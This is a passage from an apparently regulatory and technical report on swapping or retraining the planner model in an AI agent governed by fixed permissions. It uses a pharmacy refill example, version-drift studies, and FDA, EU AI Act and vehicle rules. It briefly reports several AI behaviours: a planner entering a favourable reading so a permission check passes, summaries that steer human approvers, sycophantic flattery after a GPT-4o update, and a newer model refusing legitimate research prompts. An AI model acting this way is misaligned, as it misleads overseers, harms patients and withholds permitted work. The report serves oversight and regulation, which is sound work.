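Suppose the pharmacy adds a rule that the agent may renew lisinopril only if the patient's latest blood pressure reading is below 160/100. A patient writes that her reading was 135/85 in the spring but 178/110 on Sunday. The new planner enters 135/85 in the form. As with the "no new symptoms" box, the permission layer can check only what the planner enters, so it allows the renewal.

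How often handoffs between components cause errors can depend heavily on the model. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) examined agents that check for money laundering and compared a single agent with versions split into several components. When one component summarised a case for the next, facts were lost and the agent reached the wrong outcome under its policy. The effect was 56–85% for a model with 32 billion parameters when the fact had to survive two handoffs, but only 3–6% for GPT-4.1 mini. Neither model showed the effect when a single component did all the work. The errors went in both directions, because a summary could omit a finding that cleared a customer as easily as one that raised suspicion. The experiment didn't include frontier models or establish whether better handoff instructions would solve the problem.

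Stored notes can also introduce false data. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* tested two small open models on 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. Each model answered from its own notes and from the other model's. With the other model's notes, one model's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points and the other's fell by 13.3. Records with fixed fields, such as a project's deadline, transferred with almost no change.

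Most of the error in the notes arose because the model that wrote them left facts out. Even a better reader can't recover those facts without the original text. Rebuilding the notes from the full history brought the new model to 90% of its normal performance in 34 of 48 cases in one direction, while rewriting the existing notes never did. This is a reason for the pharmacy to store allergies and readings as fields and to keep patients' original messages.

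### Failing to act or refer

A patient with two days' insulin left sends a message asking for a refill and mentioning that she has moved. The new planner proposes only a change of address. The permission layer never receives a renewal or a referral to check, so its log has no entry for the refill. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Sapien, which does not intervene when a planted instruction causes the agent to stop working.

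A supplier can cause failures like this by making a model more cautious. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave the same 141 biology research prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, about 16% of the set, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. It was no better at detecting harmful requests. A laboratory that upgraded its planner from 4.6 to 4.7 would have lost some legitimate work without gaining any protection on this test.

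The pharmacy could detect the insulin case if its log started when a message arrived rather than when the planner made a proposal. It could then list every message that had produced no renewal, refusal or referral within an hour. The list would still miss the insulin message if the planner's address change counted as an outcome, so the pharmacy would have to track refill requests specifically and use something other than the planner to identify them.

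### Influence on the people who approve actions

Many permission layers pass risky actions to a person, who often decides from a summary that the planner wrote. Suppose the old planner wrote, "Patient reports dizziness, possibly unrelated," and the new one writes, "Patient stable on current dose." The pharmacist, who has forty referrals to clear, approves the renewal, and the log records a valid approval by an authorised person.

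There is little direct evidence on approvers, but suppliers' updates change how models try to influence people. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) compared the March, May and June 2025 releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted how often each tried to persuade a user on harmful topics. The May release tried very often on extreme topics, contrary to Google's policy, and the June release tried much less often. The test did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

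The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

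OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the update's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

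ChatGPT was not a governed system of the kind discussed here, but a permission layer would not have stopped it from agreeing with users, because agreement is not an action that permissions cover. The user trials are more troubling for an approver, because a pharmacy that chose between planners by asking its pharmacists which summaries they preferred would be relying on the same kind of signal that misled OpenAI.

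### How much behaviour changes between versions

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March 2023 version to 51.1% for the June version. Half the numbers were composite, and the June version called almost all 1,000 composite, so the drop reflected a change in how the model tended to answer, not simply a loss of mathematical skill.

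*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-using agents on 33 tasks in which an outside service returns something the agent must use correctly later, such as an expiring download link that it must copy character for character. A simulated clock and automatic checks determined whether each run succeeded. Over three attempts at each task, GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 48.5% and GPT-5.2 in 74.8%. The three share the same pretrained base, so Wang and colleagues attribute the fall and recovery to later training. In most of its additional failures, GPT-5.1 altered data that it should have passed on unchanged.

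A loss of 22 runs out of 99 is hard to attribute to chance, even though the runs repeat only 33 tasks. The four-run difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance. An owner who upgraded from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 because it was newer would have made this part of the agent's work considerably worse.

The same upgrade can also help one owner and hurt another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well passages answered a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with one set of instructions and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. A supplier that doesn't know its customers' instructions therefore can't tell them whether an update will help.

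Negative flips appeared in this study too. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the assessors more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the results that version 3.1 had graded correctly. Grading search results is simpler than planning, but it resembles how the refill agent's planner reads a message and assigns it to a category.

Changes in format are less worrying in a governed system. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 programming prompts by hand on seven Claude models. Code for logins and database queries held up well, while structured output varied. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. The test was too small to give reliable rates. A permission layer that accepts only typed fields would reject most such output, and the log would show a sudden rise in refusals.

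A planner may also reach the same result by different steps. According to *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 tool operations and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. The newer model made 72.1% of its recognised edits through short Python scripts. A rule that inspects an agent's ordinary editing command would not apply to those edits, and a script is much harder to check than a named command. Even with the model unchanged, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest level increased its actions from 24.2 to 43.4.

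Instructions don't reliably hold behaviour steady. When Kang and colleagues told three models that their underlying system had been updated and that they should keep to their established principles, compliance did not change significantly in any of them. Inherited history has more effect, though not always a helpful one. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found that a model that takes over another's past sessions starts to reason more like its predecessor, at least in shopping and travel planning. An approver who tests the new planner with an empty memory may therefore see different behaviour from what the owner gets after the swap.

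### Is a more capable planner safer under the same permissions?

On familiar tasks, newer models generally make fewer dangerous choices. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models in the role of a robot that looks after patients. Newer models broke safety rules less often, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. The improvement was consistent for Claude and GPT models and less consistent for Gemini and Qwen. If the same trend holds for prescriptions, a pharmacy that keeps an old planner because it was approved may be accepting more wrong renewals than necessary.

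Greater capability can also make an agent more persistent. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks required the agent to wait before contacting a busy service again. GPT-4o averaged 0.80, while GPT-5 scored zero because the more capable models retried too aggressively. This is only one task. A persistent planner is also more likely to find a permitted route that the people who wrote the rules overlooked.

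More capable planners can also carry out longer plans. The evaluator METR measures this with a time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold during a twelve-month approval like Utah's.

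The number of possible plans grows much faster than their length. An agent with ten kinds of permitted action has 1,000 possible sequences of three steps and ten billion of ten steps. Most of these sequences are pointless, but the people who wrote the rules can consider every short one and only a tiny fraction of the long ones. The permissions may have been adequate mainly because the old planner could not plan reliably beyond a few steps.

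The growth rate is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated the figures, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

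The pharmacy also can't estimate the refill agent's error rate from a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, while the pharmacy needs to know whether the planner fails once in 1,000 requests or twice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring even a horizon at 99% reliability would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It also warns that the test tasks are cleaner than most real work, which often involves other people and has no automatic measure of success.

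AI models' judgement seems to be improving more slowly than their ability to finish long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two METR tests of judgement. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither test resembles a pharmacist's work. Still, permissions that check steps one at a time are a bad match for a planner that can carry out a day's work but is poor at judging which work to do.

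Whether the upgrade is safer therefore depends largely on how much the permissions allow. The refill agent can only renew, refuse or refer, and each action concerns one patient, so the ability to make long plans gives it little extra power. A more capable planner would probably make fewer wrong renewals, although the pharmacy would still have to watch for missed requests and overconfident summaries. Long plans give far more power to a coding agent that is allowed to run any command in a folder. If its permissions were written when its planner could manage an hour's work, the owner needs to review them again before installing a planner that can manage a day's work.

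## When does the law treat a changed planner as a new product?

No regulator could review every change to every product, so product laws separate changes that a maker may just record from changes that need a new approval. The United States has such a rule for medical devices, the European Union has one for AI systems, and the United Nations has one for vehicle software, but none of them mentions a replaceable planner.

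Three changes to the refill agent show how the rules differ, assuming the agent counts as a medical device. In the first, the agent's maker retrains the planner on a year of pharmacists' corrections so that it makes fewer mistakes with blood thinners. In the second, the maker replaces the planner with a cheaper model from a different supplier. In the third, the maker adds one line of instructions. The agent already sends each patient a short message explaining its decision, and the new line lets the planner add advice about which over-the-counter painkillers the patient can take. None of these changes affects the permission layer or the executor, and the permission layer doesn't check the wording of messages.

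### The American test for medical devices

Many medical devices reach the American market through a premarket notification called a 510(k), in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires another notification for a major change in intended use or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The maker must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the changed device, according to the text published by FindLaw, and it can't sell the device until the FDA clears it.

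The maker is the first to judge whether a changed planner counts as a new product. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is nonbinding guidance, tells makers to assess the risks of a change and decide whether to submit a new 510(k). A maker that decides not to submit keeps its written reasons on file, and an FDA investigator can ask to see them.

The guidance includes a flowchart. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to bring the device back to its cleared specification, usually needs no submission. For anything else, a submission is likely to be necessary if any of these is true:

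- The change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control.
- The change requires a new or altered control against serious harm.
- The change could significantly affect the device's clinical performance.

Under the first condition, the fixed part of the system can affect whether a new planner requires a new submission. A new planner may propose unlisted drugs more often than the old one, but the cleared permission layer already blocks them, so this risk is no reason for a new submission. The permission layer can't detect the remark made by the patient whose lips swelled, however. Her reaction can kill, and a new planner may miss such remarks more often, so this risk could be a reason for a new submission. A maker that hopes to change planners freely therefore has a reason to cover as many dangers as it can with fixed checks, though a change in clinical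 performance could still require a submission.

The test also covers improvements. The FDA advises that a change meant to significantly improve clinical outcomes, or to reduce a known risk, is likely to need a new submission regardless of the flowchart's result. In one of its examples, the maker of an infusion pump replaces a single alarm for a blocked line with two that show which side of the pump the blockage is on. That change needs a new submission. Retraining the planner to make significantly fewer mistakes with blood thinners probably would too.

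If a change could significantly affect safety, the maker has to submit it for review even when every test goes as expected. When a test gives an unexpected result, the maker has to reconsider any decision not to submit.

Small changes also add up, since the maker must compare each new version with the device the FDA last cleared, not with the previous version. Suppose the refill agent's maker retrains the planner four times, and each round raises the rate of wrong renewals by 0.02 percentage points. No single increase looks serious, but the maker has to judge the full rise from 0.1% in the cleared version to 0.18% in the fourth retrained one.

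The FDA warns that completely rewriting a core algorithm, one that directly serves the device's intended use, may require a submission even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because the rewrite may affect performance indirectly. This is the most relevant advice for replacing a planner, since a planner from another supplier is at least as different from its predecessor as rewritten code would be.

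Two of the FDA's examples suggest how it would treat a planner swap. In one, a maker improves the algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. The maker has to submit the change to the FDA because it affects how many of these rhythms the algorithm detects. In the other, another company releases a new version of the blood-oxygen sensor in a bedside monitor. The sensor still collects and processes data to the same specification, and the monitor needs only a software change to recognise the new version number, so the monitor's maker can file a note. A planner swap would resemble the sensor case if the maker had a specification for the planner's judgement as exact as the one for the sensor's data. The refill agent has no such specification, so the heart-rhythm case is the closer match.

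The painkiller instruction raises the question of intended use, which the FDA covers in a companion document, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). A maker has some room to argue about whether a change in use is "major", but would struggle to call this one minor, because advising on combinations of drugs is a different medical task from renewing a prescription and can cause different injuries. Ibuprofen, for instance, can harm the kidneys of some people who take lisinopril.

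The FDA has already cleared a device that divides its work in a similar way: UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A conversational agent collects readings and symptoms by voice or chat, and a separate clinical service calculates the dose from a plan the patient's clinician has set. When the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, it also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the company may make later without a new submission. None of the five categories in that list mentions replacing the conversational agent. If a replacement fell outside them, the company would have to apply the ordinary test itself. If it wrongly decided not to submit, the statute would treat the product as adulterated and misbranded.

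### The European test for high-risk AI

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include hiring tools and many medical devices. These systems must meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among others. Before selling one, the provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which for many medical devices involves an outside certifier.

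Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines that as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

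Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that keep learning while in use. A change to such a system or its performance isn't substantial if the provider determined it in advance at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr, a professor of machine learning at the University of Regensburg, applies the definition to a retailer's hiring tool. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that Apple, Microsoft and other members supported or advised. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge its own staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial unless the initial assessment anticipated it. Routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications is harder to classify because performance may shift slightly between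 demographic groups.

The refill agent's retraining raises the same difficulty. If the provider's documents described annual retraining and set limits on its results, the change would probably fall outside the definition. If they never mentioned retraining, the answer would depend on whether the change had "affected" compliance, and the definition doesn't specify whether an improvement counts.

Schnurr also considers a swap, in which the hiring tool's vendor installs a newer general-purpose model and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. In Schnurr's analysis, whether this change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update or the exception for continued learning covers it. That exception fits the refill agent poorly, because a model from another supplier hasn't learned anything in the pharmacy. The provider's better argument is that it planned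 from the start to replace the planner. But a sentence in the file such as "we may change models" would exempt almost anything if it counted as a plan, and the Act doesn't establish how detailed a plan must be. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment.

The painkiller instruction is easier to classify because it modifies the intended purpose. Unless the provider planned for it, the modification is substantial even if the agent's accuracy hasn't changed.

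### Which European duties apply now

As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The amendment didn't postpone Article 43, which has technically applied since August 2026 but has no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk begin to apply. For now, medical-device law would mainly govern a refill agent sold in Europe as a medical device. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where that law gives protection equal to the AI Act's, and it may then limit some of the Act's duties for such products.

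The amendment also lets a maker that lawfully sells the first copy of the refill agent before August 2, 2028 go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the maker must meet all of them, including the conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The original Act's recitals treat "significant change" here as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so a planner swap raises the same doubts. A cautious maker might keep its 2028 planner for years to avoid the question, even though newer models often make fewer dangerous choices.

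### How vehicle regulators handle updates

Carmakers send software updates to vehicles years after an authority has approved the design. Under UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, authorities approve the carmaker's update process as well as the vehicle. The EU has required compliance for all new cars since July 2024, while the United States doesn't use the UN system.

To get its vehicles approved under the regulation, a carmaker first needs a certificate, which lasts up to three years. An approval authority issues it once the carmaker shows that it has procedures for planning, checking and recording updates, together called a software update management system. For each later update, the carmaker works out which vehicles should receive it and whether their other software is compatible. It also checks whether the update adds or alters a function and whether it could affect any type-approved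 system, such as the brakes or the steering. If no approved system is affected, the carmaker records its reasoning and releases the update. Otherwise the carmaker goes to the authority, which can accept the change under the existing approval, extend the approval or require a new one.

An identifier called an RXSWIN ties the software to the approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so an R79SWIN identifies the software behind a steering approval under Regulation 79. The carmaker keeps a list of the exact software versions that belong to each identifier, with data for detecting altered files. Inspectors can read the identifier through the car's standard diagnostic connection, or check the carmaker's declared software versions if the car doesn't store the identifier. The identifier changes when an update leads to an extended or new approval, but a minor fix can leave it unchanged.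 By contrast, a digest of the model file, as proposed for credit decisions, would change with every edit.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic includes no comparable identifier. With one, an inspector could learn on any day which planner, instructions and rules the service was running and whether the state had accepted that combination.

The rest of the scheme is harder to transfer. The steering regulation sets performance requirements and tests, so engineers can determine whether an update affects what the authority approved. No regulation defines an acceptable refill decision in that way. A certificate could show that the refill agent's maker has a sound procedure for judging planner changes, but the maker would still have to decide what counts as a change in judgement. The painkiller instruction would be easier to handle, because the procedure includes a check for new functions.

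### Where a planner swap falls

| Change to the refill agent | US device rule | EU AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | Vehicle-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner retrained to reduce mistakes | New submission likely if the maker intends a significant improvement | Depends on the original plan and on the effect on compliance | Maker checks whether approved performance changes |
| Planner swapped for another supplier's model | New submission likely, as for a rewritten core algorithm | Unsettled | Same check, with no agreed test of judgement |
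| Instruction added to advise on painkillers | New submission likely, for a new intended use | Substantial unless planned | New function, so the maker must assess it against the approval |

Adding one sentence of instructions that gives the product a new purpose has the clearest legal result, even though it changes no weights, because a regulator can read the purpose in a document. Replacing billions of weights while keeping the purpose the same is much harder to classify.

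American and European rules treat evidence differently, which is one reason risk doesn't settle whether a changed planner is a new product. Suppose the maker runs the new planner on 50,000 old requests and finds the same error rate as before. In the United States, the maker probably still has to submit the change, because the rule uses the word "could". In Europe, the maker can argue that the swap isn't substantial because it hasn't affected compliance. That argument might fail, because one of the Act's recitals refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, which is close to the American wording.

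Foreseeability is no easier to apply. Every maker can foresee that it will replace its planner, but it can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. A plan can list the tests that a replacement must pass, but the exemption's usefulness depends largely on whether a regulator accepts those tests as a description of the change.

Even a well-planned change can have effects beyond the product under review. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, another uses the score to advise on anaesthetic, and a ward alarm uses it to set its sensitivity. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. That update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarm may perform worse even though nobody has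 changed it. Something similar could happen at the pharmacy if a new planner referred different patients and another program used those referrals to decide whom a pharmacist should call first.

### Who becomes responsible for the change

So far the agent's maker has made each change, but a pharmacy that bought the agent could make the same ones. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose, also becomes its provider. A pharmacy that added the painkiller instruction itself could therefore take on the duties of a manufacturer, including a new conformity assessment. Under American device law, a company similarly becomes a remanufacturer if it significantly changes a finished device's performance,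 safety specifications or intended use.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without making any technical change. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it using only a prompt template, a job description and a batch of CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the purpose it chose. It is less clear whether the same applies to a company whose recruiters use the chat system to summarise CVs but compare candidates by hand.

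The new provider needs information that only the original provider has. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must cooperate with the new one. The European Union says this can include sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its component suppliers, including the planner's supplier, on the information and technical access it needs. Breaking these duties can lead to a fine.

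A separate rule determines who is responsible for the planner itself. Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a company that retrains someone else's model may become one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens if the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for the rest.

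Retraining by the pharmacy would come nowhere near either limit. Suppose the planner has 100 billion parameters, and the pharmacy trains it once on a year of requests, 365,000 of them at 2,000 tokens each. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, so

6 × 10¹¹ × 7.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about 1/76 of the lower limit and less than 1/7,000 of the higher one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional. Even in those cases, the modifier's duties cover only the modification.

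But the amount of computation used in retraining is a poor guide to how much a planner's decisions have changed. The pharmacy could double the rate of wrong renewals by retraining its planner and still not become a model provider. It might, however, become the provider of the whole refill agent, because the test for substantial modification concerns compliance and purpose and has no computation threshold.

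The limit also doesn't apply to the model's original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines treat everything a developer later builds on the same large pretraining run as one model. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 share a pretrained base, so on that reading they would be the same model, even though GPT-5.1 did far worse than the other two in Wang and colleagues' tests. A refill agent's provider can't assume that its planner behaves as before just because it is still the same model under European law.

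These rules work best when a person or company decides to make a change. A planner with long-term memory might start answering questions about painkillers because patients keep asking them and its stored notes show that they liked the answers. Nobody would have edited an instruction or chosen a new purpose. Schnurr considers Article 25 badly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and suggests that regulators may need to give more guidance on who is responsible for them.

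## How do regulators approve changes to medical software in advance?

A maker that would need a new 510(k) every time it retrained its planner can ask the FDA to approve the retraining in advance. To do this, it submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), like UpDoc's, with the device. An owner who expects to change planners every few months would want the same arrangement, so it matters which changes the FDA accepts in a plan and which ones makers have asked for.

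### From a discussion paper to a statute

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same while people use it. That works for a hip implant, but makers of AI software expect to retrain it as they collect more data.

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing that makers of medical software describe planned changes in advance. Each plan would consist of "pre-specifications", which list what the maker intends to change, and an "algorithm change protocol" for making and testing each change. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal would hold makers responsible for how their systems performed in real use, and a change of intended use would restart the approval process.

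Congress wrote such plans into law on December 29, 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The changed device must keep its intended use and, if it came to market through a 510(k), must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older device the maker compared it to. The section covers all devices, not only software.

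Section 515C also stops planned changes from lowering the standard for other products. Suppose a maker updates its device four times under a plan, and a rival then wants to show that its own product is equivalent. The rival must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed before the four updates. Otherwise, the next device could be judged against a version that the FDA had never examined as a whole. The updated version can serve as a predicate (the device used for comparison) only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

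The FDA published its advice on writing a change plan for an AI device, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024, after a draft in April 2023. It reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The current version (FDA, 2025) still recommends that makers describe the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. Neither version is binding.

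Other countries have followed. The FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator (MHRA) agreed on five guiding principles, which the MHRA published as *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their rules, then issued *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in August 2026. It applies to all medical device software, with or without AI. Its first principle is that a plan should be "focused and bounded", with specific changes that stay within the original intended use.

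The IMDRF document doesn't bind any country, and some regulators don't accept plans. Countries also disagree about which changes need approval. A maker that sells the same software in several markets may therefore be able to install an update in one but have to wait for a review in another.

### What a plan contains

A plan now consists of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. For example, the refill agent's maker might want advance approval to retrain its planner every year on pharmacists' corrections, so that it makes fewer mistakes with blood thinners.

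In the description of modifications, the maker lists each change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterward. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. "Retrain the planner once a year on pharmacists' corrections to reduce wrong renewals of blood thinners" comes much closer to meeting this standard than "Improve the planner," which is too vague. The maker also specifies whether every pharmacy will get the same update or each will get its own, and whether a person will release it or the software will update itself. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but treats them as more complex, and it suggests that makers set explicit limits on how much they can change.

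The modification protocol is the longest part. For each change, it covers four things.

The maker explains how it will collect new data and keep the test cases separate from its training data. The test cases should generally come from different sites, so the pharmacy chain that supplied the corrections shouldn't also supply test cases. The maker must also explain how it will establish the right answer for each case. For a refill, that might mean asking several pharmacists and settling their disagreements by a fixed rule.

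For retraining, the maker describes the model, identifies which parts may change and states the trigger, such as a certain quantity of new data or a measured drift in the inputs. The maker must justify each planned change to the model's architecture.

**Evaluation.** The maker sets the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the results a new version must achieve. It compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose the original planner wrongly renews 0.1% of requests, the first update cuts this to 0.05%, and the second returns it to 0.1%. A comparison with the original would show no loss, although patients would face twice as many wrong renewals as they did under the first update. A comparison with only the most recent version could miss a gradual decline.

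The maker explains how it will install the update, what will happen to customers who still have the old version, and how it will tell users about differences in performance. It also describes how it will watch for problems after release.

The protocol must also cover failure. If a new version misses its targets and the maker can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, reads the guidance as barring release only after an "unresolvable" failure, so a maker could fix a problem, retest and release. That is reasonable when a test server has crashed. But the maker decides which failures it can resolve, and a weak planner may eventually pass by luck if tested enough times.

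The FDA suggests a table that links each change to its methods. For the refill agent, an invented plan with two changes might look like this:

| Planned change | Data | Retraining | Evaluation | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining on pharmacists' corrections | A year of corrections for training; requests from other pharmacies for testing | Same model and settings, new examples | Fewer wrong renewals of blood thinners, and no loss on other drugs | Same release for every pharmacy, with a notice of the results |
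| Accepting messages from a new patient app | The same test messages sent by email and through the app | None | Identical proposals whichever way the message arrives | Optional feature, with new instructions for staff |

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Changes in the table that might be safe alone could cause problems together. For example, if patients write much shorter messages in the app, a planner just retrained on long emails might miss things in them. The assessment also has to cover effects on the rest of the product. For the refill agent, these could include a rise in referrals that leaves pharmacists less time for each one.

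IMDRF acknowledges that a plan can delay a product's launch, because reviewers have more to assess and in some countries they get no extra time by law. It suggests that a maker worried about delay launch without a plan and add one when it first submits a change. In the United States, if the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan, the maker can withdraw it and the FDA can still clear the device.

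### Changes that don't qualify, and departures from the plan

The FDA describes three kinds of change that may suit an AI device. The maker can improve the device's measured performance by retraining it on new data of the same type. The maker can also add inputs or compatible equipment, such as another manufacturer's scanner. Finally, if the maker has enough data on a particular group within the population the FDA authorised the device for, it can sometimes extend or tailor the device to that group.

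The statute excludes new intended uses from advance approval, so the painkiller advice from the earlier example would need its own submission, however thoroughly the maker planned it. The FDA also expects most changes to a device's indications for use (the stated patients and conditions it is for) to be too hard to assess in advance. It makes occasional exceptions, such as for naming an additional compatible device. It also warns that some changes may not be suitable for a plan, whatever the device.

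FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, illustrates which changes need a new submission with the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its maker has a plan to speed up detection by retraining, as long as accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. In the first scenario, retraining makes image processing 20% faster, and tests show that accuracy is statistically equivalent to the baseline. The maker records the change and installs it. In the second, the maker wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug that comes in the same package. This requires a new submission because the plan doesn't mention the dose, and changing it could significantly affect safety.

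A maker with a plan can make a change without a new submission if the change is in the description and the maker has followed the methods in the protocol and achieved the required results. If the change isn't in the description, the maker applies the ordinary test for significant changes, which may still show that no submission is necessary.

A maker that listed a change but didn't follow the protocol is in a worse position. A plan contains only changes that would normally require a submission, so by listing the change the maker has largely conceded that it is significant. The maker will probably need a new submission. If it releases the change without one, the government could seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale. But a maker has still followed its plan if it holds back a change that misses a target, or if it never uses the plan at all.

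The plan is also hard to change. A maker can have only one authorised version of its plan, which the FDA identifies by title and number in the clearance letter, and revising it generally requires another submission. The FDA authorises the plan for a particular version of the device. If the refill agent's maker obtained a new clearance for a planner from another supplier, it couldn't assume that the old retraining plan still applied and would have to submit a plan again with the new planner.

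### How many devices have a plan

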